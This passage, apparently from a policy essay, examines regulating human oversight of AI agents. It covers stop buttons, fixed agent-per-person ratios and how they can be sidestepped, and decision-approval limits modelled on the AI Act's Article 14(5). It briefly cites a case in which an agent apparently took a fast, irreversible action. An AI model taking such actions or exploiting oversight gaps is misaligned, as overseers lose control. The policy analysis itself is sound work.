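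The requirement for a stop button also fits agents badly. Gardhouse and colleagues note that it assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that its actions can technically be stopped or reversed. A stop button would not have helped PocketOS after nine seconds. For fast, irreversible actions, a provider can achieve the requirement's purpose only by adding a delay or an approval step, or by removing the agent's access.

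### Would a fixed ratio work?

Some rules limit how many vehicles one person may oversee. Section 107.35 of the US aviation regulations, which took effect in 2016, allowed one person to fly only one small drone at a time, unless the regulator granted a waiver. Operators have used these waivers for light shows in which one pilot is responsible for hundreds of drones flying a programmed routine. China had a looser rule, requiring roughly one remote operator for every three driverless vehicles, and regulators have since relaxed it. In both countries, the original limit proved too strict for some forms of automation.

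A ratio is at least easy to check for vehicles. An inspector can count cars and staff, and each car can make only so many trips a day. The ratio is a crude limit on workload, as Waymo's 43 cars per assistant show, but a company can't evade it by counting several cars as one.

The number of agents a person oversees is a poor measure of how much work she has to review. A developer limited to five agents could give each one five times as many tasks, let each start helper agents, or switch to a model that works ten times faster. She would still comply with the limit but have far more work to review. Someone with 20 agents that each finish one small task a week would break the limit but have plenty of time to check everything. A regulator could count helper agents too, but that would discourage using a separate agent as a reviewer.

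A rule can instead limit decisions. Article 14(5) of the AI Act does something similar for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a watchlist. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement stays the same however many agents or cameras produced the match. But it doesn't stop an employer from making those two people confirm a thousand matches a day, so such a rule would also need to limit how many consequential decisions one person may approve in a shift.
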